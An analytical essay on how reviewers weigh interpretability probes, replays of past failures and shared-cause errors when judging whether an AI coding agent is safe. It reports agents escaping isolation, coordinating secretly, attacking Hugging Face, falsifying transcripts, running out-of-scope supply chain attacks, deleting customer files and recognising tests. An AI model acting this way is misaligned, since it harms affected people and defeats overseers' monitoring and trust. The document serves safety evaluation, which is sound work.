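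Interpretability doesn't have to be reliable by itself, which is the best reply to these objections. Nanda also makes this point, noting that a sufficiently intelligent system could get around behavioural tests too. He recommends a portfolio of imperfect methods, with interpretability as one layer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had become a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. A method that misses many flawed models is still useful to a reviewer if it sometimes catches one that the tests miss.

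This reply seems right, but it depends on the method providing new information. An agent that recognises tests doesn't automatically know how to hide that recognition from a probe. But as with tests, a clean result from a probe is very weak evidence if developers trained the agent until that probe stopped flagging it. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the developers used a detector during training, and keep at least one that the developers didn't use.

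### What finding nothing is worth for the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent's reviewers combine deception probes with a search of sparse autoencoder features, and decide in advance what counts as a flag. They test this procedure on ten reference models with planted flaws and ten sound ones. Some of the sound models have odd but harmless habits, because such habits caused many false alarms in Taylor and colleagues' game. In this invented example, the procedure flags 6 of the 10 flawed models and 1 of the 10 sound ones.

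The detection rate is 0.6 and the false-alarm rate is 0.1. If the procedure then finds nothing in the coding agent, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44

Taken alone, this would reduce the probability that the agent is unsafe from 20% to 10% (odds of 0.25 to 0.11). If the procedure had flagged the agent, the ratio would have been 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and the probability would have risen to 60%. A flag would be much stronger evidence than finding nothing, because the procedure rarely flags a sound model but misses four flawed ones in ten.

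Ten flawed models are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. With 6 flagged out of 10, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 26.2% to 87.8%. If the false-alarm rate really is 10%, the consequences are:

| True detection rate | Ratio if the procedure finds nothing | Probability that the agent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 26.2% | 0.82 | 17% |
| 60% | 0.44 | 10% |
| 87.8% | 0.14 | 3% |

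The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. One flag among ten sound models is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. With a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 45%, the ratio would be 0.73.

More reference models would narrow these ranges. If the procedure flagged 60 of 100 flawed models, the interval for the detection rate would be about 50% to 70%, and the ratio would be roughly 0.33 to 0.56, again assuming a false-alarm rate of 10%. But the hundred models would have to differ in their flaws and in how the reviewers planted them.

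Any flaw in the coding agent may also be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a single narrow flaw trained into a model may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually. In their experiments, the average success rate fell from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. If the detection rate for the coding agent were 30%, half the measured rate, finding nothing would have a ratio of 0.78 and would reduce the probability that the agent is unsafe only from 20% to about 16%. The reviewers should report the 0.78 alongside the 0.44, particularly if all their reference models were easy ones.

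## Checking the system against failures already seen

Planted flaws stand in for real ones, but developers also have a growing number of real flaws to test for. When a model deletes the wrong file or enters a system without permission, its developer learns about a situation that the tests had left out. In a past-failure check, the developer turns that situation into a test and runs it on every later version. Software engineers have long done this with ordinary bugs and call it regression testing. It is harder with a language model, because the model may behave differently given the same input, and because training can remove a failure in one situation and leave it in a very similar one.

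### From an incident to a test

Suppose the disk filled up while an early prototype of the coding agent was fixing a customer's program, and the agent deleted a folder of the customer's work to make room. (The details and numbers throughout this example are illustrative.) The reviewers first record the conditions: the model version, the instructions, the tools and permissions, the state of the files, the length of the session and the safeguards in force. If they leave one out, they may be unable to reproduce the failure.

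Then they look for the cause by changing one condition at a time. They run the prototype 100 times in a copy of the original situation, and it deletes the folder in 30 runs. When they remove the warning about the full disk, it does so in 2 runs. When they restore the warning and add a note saying who owns the folder, it does so in 28. So the shortage of space triggered the deletion, not uncertainty about who owned the folder.

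Knowing the trigger still doesn't explain why the prototype reacts to it this way. The Decoder reports that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address the cause.

Next, the reviewers build the test and check that the old model fails it. If the old model passes, they haven't captured the failure. They also use the old model's failure rate to decide how many times to repeat the test. A new version that still failed 30% of the time would pass nine runs in a row only 4% of the time, so nine clean runs are fairly good evidence of a change. If the old rate were 3%, an unchanged model would pass nine runs 76% of the time, and the reviewers would need 99 runs to bring that below 5%.

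Rerunning the old model can be difficult if it was dangerous. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped all use of the research model mainly responsible and moved its files to restricted storage. That was sensible, but anyone who wants to reproduce the failure on that model now needs permission to run it and a much better sandbox.

The reviewers then write variants. Some change only surface details, such as file names or the programming language. Others keep the cause of the failure but change the situation, so that the agent runs short of memory instead of disk space, or can make room only by dropping a database table. The reviewers withhold some variants of both kinds from the people who train the model, and run the whole set on every new version.

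### How OpenAI reuses its failures

OpenAI follows much of this procedure. It often turns a failure into a fixed test and tracks the results across generations of models. If its auditing agents find a failure that the existing tests don't cover, staff confirm it and build another such test from it, which they can also use to try out a fix.

The system cards for the GPT-6.2 models describe the resulting alignment tests, which fall into five categories: getting around restrictions, misleading users, taking improper actions such as destroying data, coordinating with other agents without permission, and breaking the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The first category includes attacks on infrastructure outside the assigned task, so at least two of the five cover behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack.

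The GPT-6.2 models left out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and they had also become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, and according to thezvi this partly solved the problem. Comparing versions is most useful for catching reversals like this one, because people don't expect a better model to have become worse at something. Most of the other alignment scores stayed level, which doesn't reassure thezvi. He expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, so he thinks a developer whose scores stay the same is falling behind.

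OpenAI also compares models by replaying the same de-identified conversations from real work with each one, using the method that Williams and colleagues used for forecasting. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. That is about 1 task in 1,600 for Astra and 1 in 740 for Sol, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce. But flags for searching for credentials became more frequent even as the total fell, which a developer who tracked only the total would have missed.

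Replays can mislead when reviewers choose sessions because something went wrong in them. Suppose they collect 100 sessions in which the prototype deleted a customer's work, and the new version does so in only 30 of them. The failure rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 30%. But if the prototype fails 30% of the time in each of these sessions, it would fail in only about 30 of them if rerun. The reviewers have to rerun the old version on the same sessions and compare the two results.

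### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents still found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

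METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most agents never took part, so a test that gave a few of them ordinary tasks could easily have found nothing.

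OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. No model had ever solved 22% of the tasks (198 of 898), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Training was part of the cause. Models had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems outside their task, and this became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. In the same run, the rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

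METR and OpenAI describe the motive differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the automated scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

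This disagreement affects which test a developer should build. A test that leaves an answer key within reach would catch an agent that looks for the answers, but it might miss one that already has them and looks for how it will be graded.

METR's account is probably the better guide to the agents' motives, since its investigators read the agents' reasoning with this question in mind. But three people spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to cover, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR says are often unreliable. Their investigation also did not cover the events during training.

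The transcripts were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. A past-failure check is safer if it reconstructs the incident from logs the agent cannot write to.

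The reports suggest several checks for the coding agent, even though its job is much more ordinary:

| What OpenAI or METR found | Check for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways out | Ask for a fix that needs a missing file, and see whether the agent stops and says so |
| Agents that reasoned for longer took part more often | Repeat the same tasks with much higher limits on time and reasoning |
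| Messages from other agents drew new ones in | Leave a note from another agent that proposes a forbidden shortcut |
| Agents tried to hide how they had obtained an answer | Say that a reviewer will check the method, then compare the agent's account with an independent log |
| Training had rewarded out-of-scope probing | Search the training records for rewarded shortcuts |
| Staff saw early signs and let the work continue | Show the same signs to the team on duty in a drill, and see whether it stops the agent |

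After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The reviewers should therefore test the coding agent both as customers will use it and with only minimal instructions. If it passes only with the full instructions, its good behaviour depends on text that a customer might be able to edit.

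### What a pass shows

A pass shows only that a known fault did not return in the version tested, under the conditions tested. After agents in one of its routine evaluations acted against real people and organisations, UK AISI tested for this kind of behaviour in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results. A supply chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on, and here the targets were outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.5 never completed one. GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, with the safeguards that would normally block such attacks switched off. A reviewer who had dropped the test after GPT-5.5 passed would have missed the problem when it returned in later models.

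UK AISI also tried a variant whose instructions limited the scope to the listed, local parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It also often asked for permission first, which the two earlier models never did. When an automated reply said to use its best judgement, Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A test that scored only whether the agent asked for permission would have ranked Astra safest of the three.

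A pass is much weaker evidence of safety if the developer trained the model on the test. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the tests for prompt injection came from the same data as the training examples, so, as OpenAI acknowledged, they didn't show how well GPT-5.2 would resist new attacks. Training on known failures is a reasonable way to remove them, but a pass then shows that the training worked on those examples. Reviewers need other examples to find out whether it worked more widely.

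Held-back variants provide them. Suppose the reviewers have 60 variants of the deletion test, and the prototype fails about 30% of runs on all of them. The developers train version 1 on 40 variants and never see the other 20. The reviewers then run each variant ten times:

| | Prototype | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 variants used in training | 30% | 0.5% (2 of 400 runs) |
| 20 held-back variants | 30% | 22% (44 of 200 runs) |

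The fix is superficial. Version 1 has learned to behave well in the situations it trained on, but in others it still deletes customers' work almost as often as before. If the rate in the held-back situations had also fallen to 0.5%, the reviewers could have concluded that the fix extended to other situations of the same kind.

This works only if the held-back variants differ enough from the others. If only the file names differed, even a superficial fix would pass. Once the developers see the 22% and adjust the training until it falls, the reviewers also need new variants, because those 20 have helped to shape the model.

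Tests can leak into training data by accident. In Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warns that a model may score well because its training data contained the questions, and recommends new and varied test data. Tests based on famous incidents are especially exposed to this problem. The reports on Hugging Face are public, so later models were probably trained on them and may easily recognise a close copy of the incident as a test.

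For the coding agent, the reviewers estimate that an unsafe agent would pass all the replays, including the held-back variants, with probability 0.5, and an acceptable one with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio for a pass is

0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56

Taken alone, a pass would lower the probability that the agent is unsafe from 20% to about 12% (odds of 0.25 to 0.14). The drop isn't larger because an unsafe agent will pass if its fault is one that no earlier version had. A failure on any replay would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and would raise the probability from 20% to 56%.

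If the developers had trained the agent on every replay, an unsafe agent might pass with probability 0.85. The ratio would then be 0.94, and a pass would leave the probability at about 19%.

### Testing the assessment itself

Reviewers can also use past failures to check how good their methods are. For each failure, they take only the tests, monitors and rules in use before it happened and ask whether the process would have caught it. This is similar to backtesting, in which financial firms test trading strategies on old prices.

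The months before the Hugging Face attack show why a backtest has to include people's decisions. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions, then resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

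A backtest that checked only whether a monitor would have raised an alarm would count 27 June as a success, even though the people who received the alarm had no rule requiring them to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July how significant the message board was. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

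OpenAI has also tested its newer safeguards on the old incident. It says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring because of this incident, so the monitoring result is weaker evidence, much like a model's pass on a test it was trained on. That result also lacks a false-alarm rate. A monitor that alerted the security team every day would also have warned of this attack, but the team would soon have learned to ignore it.

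New incidents are a fairer test of a monitor because nobody designed it around them. Simulated incidents can help until new ones occur. Kumari reports that OpenAI tests its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade the monitors or switch them off.

Backtests can also reveal gaps in what an assessment covers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, one day after agents in the ExploitGym runs reached the internet. It placed the GPT-5.6 models in the company's High category for cybersecurity but reported no autonomous end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets. Within days, agents had carried out such an attack. The card may still have been right about GPT-5.6, since the research model drove most of the attack and might have been necessary for it. The larger gap was that a pre-release review does not cover a model the company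 never plans to release. OpenAI has since said it will run alignment evaluations on models it uses only internally.

The coding agent's reviewers can use a backtest to check their figure of 0.5. Suppose the company has ten earlier versions that it later judged unsafe, each because of a different fault. The reviewers test each version on every replay except those built from its own fault. This mimics their current situation, in which the new version may have a fault unlike any they have seen. If five of the ten versions pass, the backtest's estimate is also 0.5.

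Ten versions give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for five out of ten is about 19% to 81%, so if an acceptable agent passes 90% of the time, the ratio of the two rates could be from 0.21 to 0.90. More past versions would narrow the range, but very old ones may fail in ways that a current model would not.

### Estimating what remains unseen

However carefully reviewers build their replays, they cannot replay a kind of failure that nobody has seen. They can estimate how likely the next failure is to be of that sort. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing rule estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind as

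(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of observations)

Suppose the company has recorded 60 failures of earlier versions and sorted them into 25 kinds, 12 of which appeared only once. The probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is then about 12/60, or 20%.

The rule works because a failure's kind would have been new to someone who had seen the other 59 only if that kind appeared once among the 60. This is true of 12 failures, or 20%.

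The 20% is a share of failures, not the chance that a given task goes wrong, and it doesn't measure how bad a new kind of failure would be. If the estimate is right, there is about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) that at least one of the next five failures will be of a kind missing from the present list. With these numbers, a standard approximation gives the estimate a 95% margin of error of at least ten percentage points either way.

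The rule assumes that the failures are independent draws from the same source, and that the next one will come from that source too. Failures are not independent when agents influence each other. Suppose one of the 12 kinds seen once was an incident in which 700 agents joined the same attack. Reviewers should count it as one failure, which leaves the estimate at 20%. Counting it as 700 would raise the total to 759 and leave 11 kinds seen once, so the estimate would fall to 1.4% even though the reviewers had learned nothing new about other kinds of failure.

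The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers divide failures into kinds. If they sorted all 60 into five broad groups like those in the GPT-6.2 system cards, every group would probably contain several failures and the estimate would be zero. Very narrow kinds would push it towards 100%. A sensible rule is to put two failures in the same kind if a test built from one would probably have caught the other, so that the estimate reflects what the replays can catch. The reviewers should decide how to group the failures before they count.

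A new model breaks the assumption of a constant source, because it may be able to do things its predecessors couldn't and so fail in ways that were impossible before. The 20% figure is therefore probably too low after a large jump in ability.

Software testers have used the same rule in fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks it. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats each new program behaviour like a new species in an ecological survey, and uses estimators of this kind to judge how much a fuzzing campaign has left to find. But many fuzzers use what they have already found to choose their next inputs. Böhme and colleagues showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the usual estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for these fuzzers, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the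 campaign goes on.

Auditing agents and human red teams adapt in much the same way, so the plain Good-Turing estimate is poorly suited to the failures they find. A team that keeps returning to a productive line of attack will record many failures of one kind and few that appear only once, which makes the list look more complete than it is. The coding agent's reviewers should apply the estimate to failures from ordinary use or randomly chosen tasks, and use the auditing agents to search for the missing kinds. UK AISI found that information from earlier incidents helped it assess models, but it calls how to spot failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

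## Combining evidence whose errors may be shared

The evaluations, interpretability search and replays of past failures found no problems with the coding agent. The likelihood ratios for these results are 0.24, 0.44 and 0.56 respectively, and the reviewers need to know how strong the combined evidence is.

Different kinds of evidence help because each can catch flaws that the others miss. Suppose two methods each miss half of all unsafe agents. If their misses are unrelated, only a quarter of unsafe agents get past both. If they miss the same agents, half get past both and the second method adds nothing. Each method's miss rate is the same in both cases, so reviewers can't tell from those rates alone which case they are in.

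Misses coincide when there is a shared cause of error, meaning one fact that makes several kinds of evidence wrong at the same time. The coding agent's evidence could have several:

| Possible shared cause of error | Evidence it would make wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent recognises tests and behaves better in them | Evaluations and replays |
| The same language model grades both sets of tests and overlooks the same kind of harm | Evaluations and replays |
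| The reviewers misunderstand what customers would count as harm | All three, because the reviewers also used their own idea of harm when they planted flaws in the reference models |
| Training taught the agent to avoid the detectors as well as to pass the tests | All three |
| The company releases a different version from the one it tested | All three |

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which several people separately write a program from the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. The method is attractive because two versions that each fail on 1 input in 1,000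 will fail together on only 1 input in 1,000,000 if their failures are independent.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program, which read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, to avoid filtering out faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new tests and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

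Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. That is about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures had been independent, which is about 126 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Roughly half of all the faults appeared in more than one of the students' programs. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Other students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways that can happen. The students' training didn't explain the shared faults, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both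 universities.

Knight and Leveson suggest that different people may go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are simply harder, and that debugging and testing may remove mistakes only one person makes but leave those that many people make. The second explanation, if correct, is worrying for AI developers. A developer fixes the flaws that its methods find during training, so those that remain at release are more likely to be flaws that all of its methods miss.

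Extra versions may still be useful, since on about 92% of the experiment's tests where any program failed, only one did. A vote among all 27 would have been right every time, although a real system would have only two or three versions. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other problems. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately.

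A developer could still hope that its own versions or methods are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify this assumption for software that must almost never fail. Joint failures would be so rare that nobody could run enough tests to count them.

### Safety arguments with two legs

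Safety engineers use a similar idea, the multi-legged argument, to argue that a system is safe. Each leg supports the same claim with its own evidence and assumptions. The safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had two legs, one about the quality of the development process and the other about the finished software.

A second line of evidence is useful mainly because the assumptions behind the first may be false. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of a system that has handled 4,603 test cases without a failure. If the tests represent real use, this gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. But if the engineers are only 99% sure that the tests represent real use, their doubt about the failure rate roughly doubles, from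 1% to 2%. More tests of the same kind cannot bring that doubt below 1%.

Let a be the doubt that remains when a leg's assumptions are true, and p the probability that they are false. If the engineers cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, then the doubt after one leg is at most

a(1 − p) + p

When a and p are both 0.1, this is 0.19, so the leg gives 81% confidence in the claim. Now suppose there is a second leg just as good as the first, and let r be the probability that the assumptions of both legs are false. If two sound legs are no stronger than one, the doubt is at most a(1 − r) + r, and the result depends on r:

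| Probability that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0.05 | 85.5% |
| 0.10 (they are always false together) | 81%, the same as with one leg |

These figures can't exceed 90%, because even two sound legs leave a doubt of 0.1. If two sound legs instead made the claim certain, independent legs would give 97.2%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this is probably too optimistic. A proof and a set of tests work well together, because a proof with true assumptions leaves no doubt. If each has an independent 10% chance of resting on false assumptions, the pair gives 98.1%, compared with 81% for the tests alone and 90% for the proof alone.

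Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions behind different legs of an argument are usually independent. If engineers discover that their tests didn't represent real use, they have reason to doubt their understanding of the system, and therefore their specification too. Even physicists, who rely on independent repetition, were overconfident for more than a century about the values of constants such as the speed of light.

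Engineers can try to choose legs with different weaknesses. For the coding agent, this would mean using a language model to grade the evaluations and people to grade the replays. This usually takes more work, because a leg that avoids the first leg's assumptions may need much more evidence to be equally convincing.

### When more good news reduces confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies a safety argument with two legs, one based on testing and the other on formal verification. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain facts and a table of probabilities shows how each fact depends on those that point to it. These facts include the system's true failure rate and whether the specification and the oracle are correct. The oracle decides whether the system passed a test, so in an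 AI evaluation the grader is the oracle.

In one example, either leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 about the claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Using both legs reduces the doubt to 0.045.

In another example, the second leg adds almost nothing. Clean tests alone would raise confidence from 59% to 71%, but if the system has already passed verification, they raise it only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

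The second leg can even lower confidence. In a third example, confidence begins at 80%, and 10,006 clean tests raise it to 99.96%. The system then passes formal verification, and confidence falls to 96.7%, even though passing would have raised confidence if it had been the only evidence.

This happens because a pass can be evidence that the check itself is faulty. Littlewood and Wright assume that any system will pass verification against an incorrect specification, while very few will pass against a correct one. In the third example, passing verification raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. A wrong specification makes a wrong oracle much more likely, so the engineers also lose some confidence in the clean tests.

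Littlewood and Wright found these examples partly by numerical search, and they say that some of the assumed beliefs look unrealistic. They take no position on whether the problem will arise with real experts and systems. Reviewers should still recognise the pattern. If the coding agent passed every test, including some they believed impossible, they would be right to inspect the grader before trusting the result.

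### The combined calculation for the coding agent

To combine the agent's three results, the reviewers need the probabilities behind each ratio. All of these come from the invented example and are illustrative:

| Clean result | Probability if the agent is unsafe | Probability if it is acceptable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 0.206 | 0.854 | 0.24 |
| Interpretability search | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
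| Replays of past failures | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

If the errors are independent, the reviewers can multiply the ratios:

- combined ratio: 0.24 × 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.06;
- odds that the agent is unsafe: 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015;
- probability: 0.015 / 1.015 = 1.5%.

The probability has fallen from 20% to 1.5%, which looks like a very good result.

Now suppose an unsafe agent has a 30% chance of being the kind that recognises tests and passes both the evaluations and the replays. Otherwise it passes them as often as the table shows. An acceptable agent behaves as before, and the interpretability search still works equally well on both kinds of unsafe agent. Then:

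- an unsafe agent passes both behavioural checks with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.206 × 0.5 = 0.372;
- an acceptable agent passes both with probability 0.854 × 0.9 = 0.769;
- the ratio for the two checks together is 0.372 / 0.769 = 0.484;
- with the interpretability search, the ratio is 0.484 × 0.444 = 0.215;
- the odds are 0.25 × 0.215 = 0.054, a probability of 5.1%.

Finally, suppose the search also finds nothing in the agents that recognise tests, perhaps because they learned to hide from detectors during the same training. The reviewers can no longer treat the search separately:

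- an unsafe agent passes all three checks with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.206 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.329;
- an acceptable agent passes all three with probability 0.854 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.692;
- the ratio is 0.329 / 0.692 = 0.475;
- the odds are 0.25 × 0.475 = 0.119, a probability of 10.6%.

The same three clean results can therefore leave the agent seven times as likely to be unsafe as the simple multiplication suggests.

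If the reviewers add the results one at a time under the last set of assumptions, passing the evaluations reduces the probability that the agent is unsafe from 20% to about 11.5%. Most unsafe agents that don't recognise tests would have failed the evaluations, so among the unsafe agents that pass, the share that do recognise tests rises from 30% to 68%. An unsafe agent that passes the evaluations will therefore probably pass the replays too, and passing them has a ratio of 0.93 instead of 0.56. Finding nothing in the interpretability search then has a ratio of 0.98 instead of 0.44, so the last two methods hardly change the estimate.

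The probability that the agent is unsafe rises from 1.5% to 10.6% partly because each method is weaker than the reviewers thought and partly because the methods fail together. If each method independently had a 30% chance of failing completely on an unsafe agent, the probability would be 5.7%. The rest of the increase, from 5.7% to 10.6%, comes from the methods failing on the same agents.

Nobody has measured the 30%, so the reviewers should try other values:

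| Chance that an unsafe agent recognises tests and passes both behavioural checks | Probability unsafe if the interpretability search still works | Probability unsafe if it fails in the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 7.4% | 15.8% |

Even a 10% chance that all three methods will fail together roughly triples the estimate. In this example, learning more about that chance would be much more useful than running another few thousand tests.

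### A limit on what behaviour can reveal

Kaur gives a general reason why more tests wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a model that works out that it is being tested adopts a single strategy for all its tests, such as behaving as well as possible. Whether the model is safe affects its choice of strategy, and the strategy determines everything the testers see. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that the results can't contain more information about the model's safety than the strategy does. This limit applies to all the behavioural sources taken together, however many there are.

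Suppose that 30% of unsafe coding agents recognise every test and behave in it exactly as an acceptable agent would. Any set of test results is then at least 0.3 times as probable from an unsafe agent as from an acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.3. If the prior odds that the coding agent is unsafe are 0.25, testing can't lower them below 0.075. The probability that it is unsafe therefore stays at about 7% or more, even after a million clean tests.

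Interpretability can lower this limit because it doesn't depend only on what the agent chooses to do. If the search still flags 60% of the agents that recognise tests, the limit falls from 7% to about 3%. If the search fails on those agents too, the limit stays close to 7%.

Kaur acknowledges that the argument doesn't prove how tight the limit is in practice. The argument also depends on a single strategy covering all the tests. An agent that recognises crude tests but not realistic ones will still reveal something in the realistic ones, which is a good reason to vary how tests are built.

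### Ways of combining the evidence

Multiplying ratios requires only two probabilities for each result, but it also assumes that the results are independent once one knows whether the agent is unsafe. Reviewers can't tell from the arithmetic whether that assumption holds. A result with a ratio of 0.8 is very weak evidence, but ten of them multiply to 0.11, which looks like strong evidence. A team could get that figure by splitting one set of tests into ten reports. Reviewers who do multiply should use adjusted ratios, such as the 0.93 for the replays.

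A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause directly. For the coding agent, the network would include a node for whether the agent recognises tests, with arrows to the evaluations and the replays. It would also include an arrow from that node to the interpretability search if the search can fail in the same cases. The 5.1% and 10.6% figures come from two very small networks of this kind.

The numbers are hard to supply. Littlewood and Wright needed 12 parameters for a simplified argument with only two legs, and most describe beliefs that nobody can check against data. Leaving out an arrow assumes that two things are unrelated, and this assumption is easy to overlook. Littlewood and Wright noticed their strange results because they had worked out the formulas. They warn that people who only put numbers into the usual software may trust an answer they wouldn't believe if they understood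 it. Reviewers who use a network should at least change each doubtful number and see how much the answer changes.

If reviewers can't supply all the numbers, they can look for the worst case that fits the numbers they have. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The method then finds the most pessimistic prior beliefs consistent with that statement and updates them using records of the system in operation.

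The reviewers could treat the links between their three methods in a similar way. An unsafe agent can't pass all three checks more often than it passes the hardest one, so it passes all three at most 20.6% of the time. An acceptable agent fails them 14.6%, 10% and 10% of the time, so it passes all three at least 65.4% of the time. The highest possible ratio of these two pass rates is 0.206 / 0.654 = 0.31, which gives a 7.3% probability that the agent is unsafe. This is the worst case only if the individual pass rates are right. The 10.6% figure is higher because an agent that recognises tests also passes each check more often than the reviewers had estimated.

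Some assessors prefer words to numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety cases often make a yes-or-no claim, such as that deployment poses no unacceptable risk, when the evidence can't support a plain yes. A verbal scale such as "weak", "moderate" and "strong" lets an assessor express a degree of support without inventing a probability, and Anthropic uses such ratings. The scale needs a written definition of each grade, with examples, and a rule for combining grades.

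Without such a rule, people tend to treat several moderate results as one strong one. All three of the coding agent's results could reasonably be rated as moderate evidence of safety, but together they leave a probability of 1.5% or 10.6%, depending on a shared cause that the ratings don't include. Two readers can also understand "moderate" very differently without finding out that they disagree, whereas a colleague can dispute a specific figure such as 5%.

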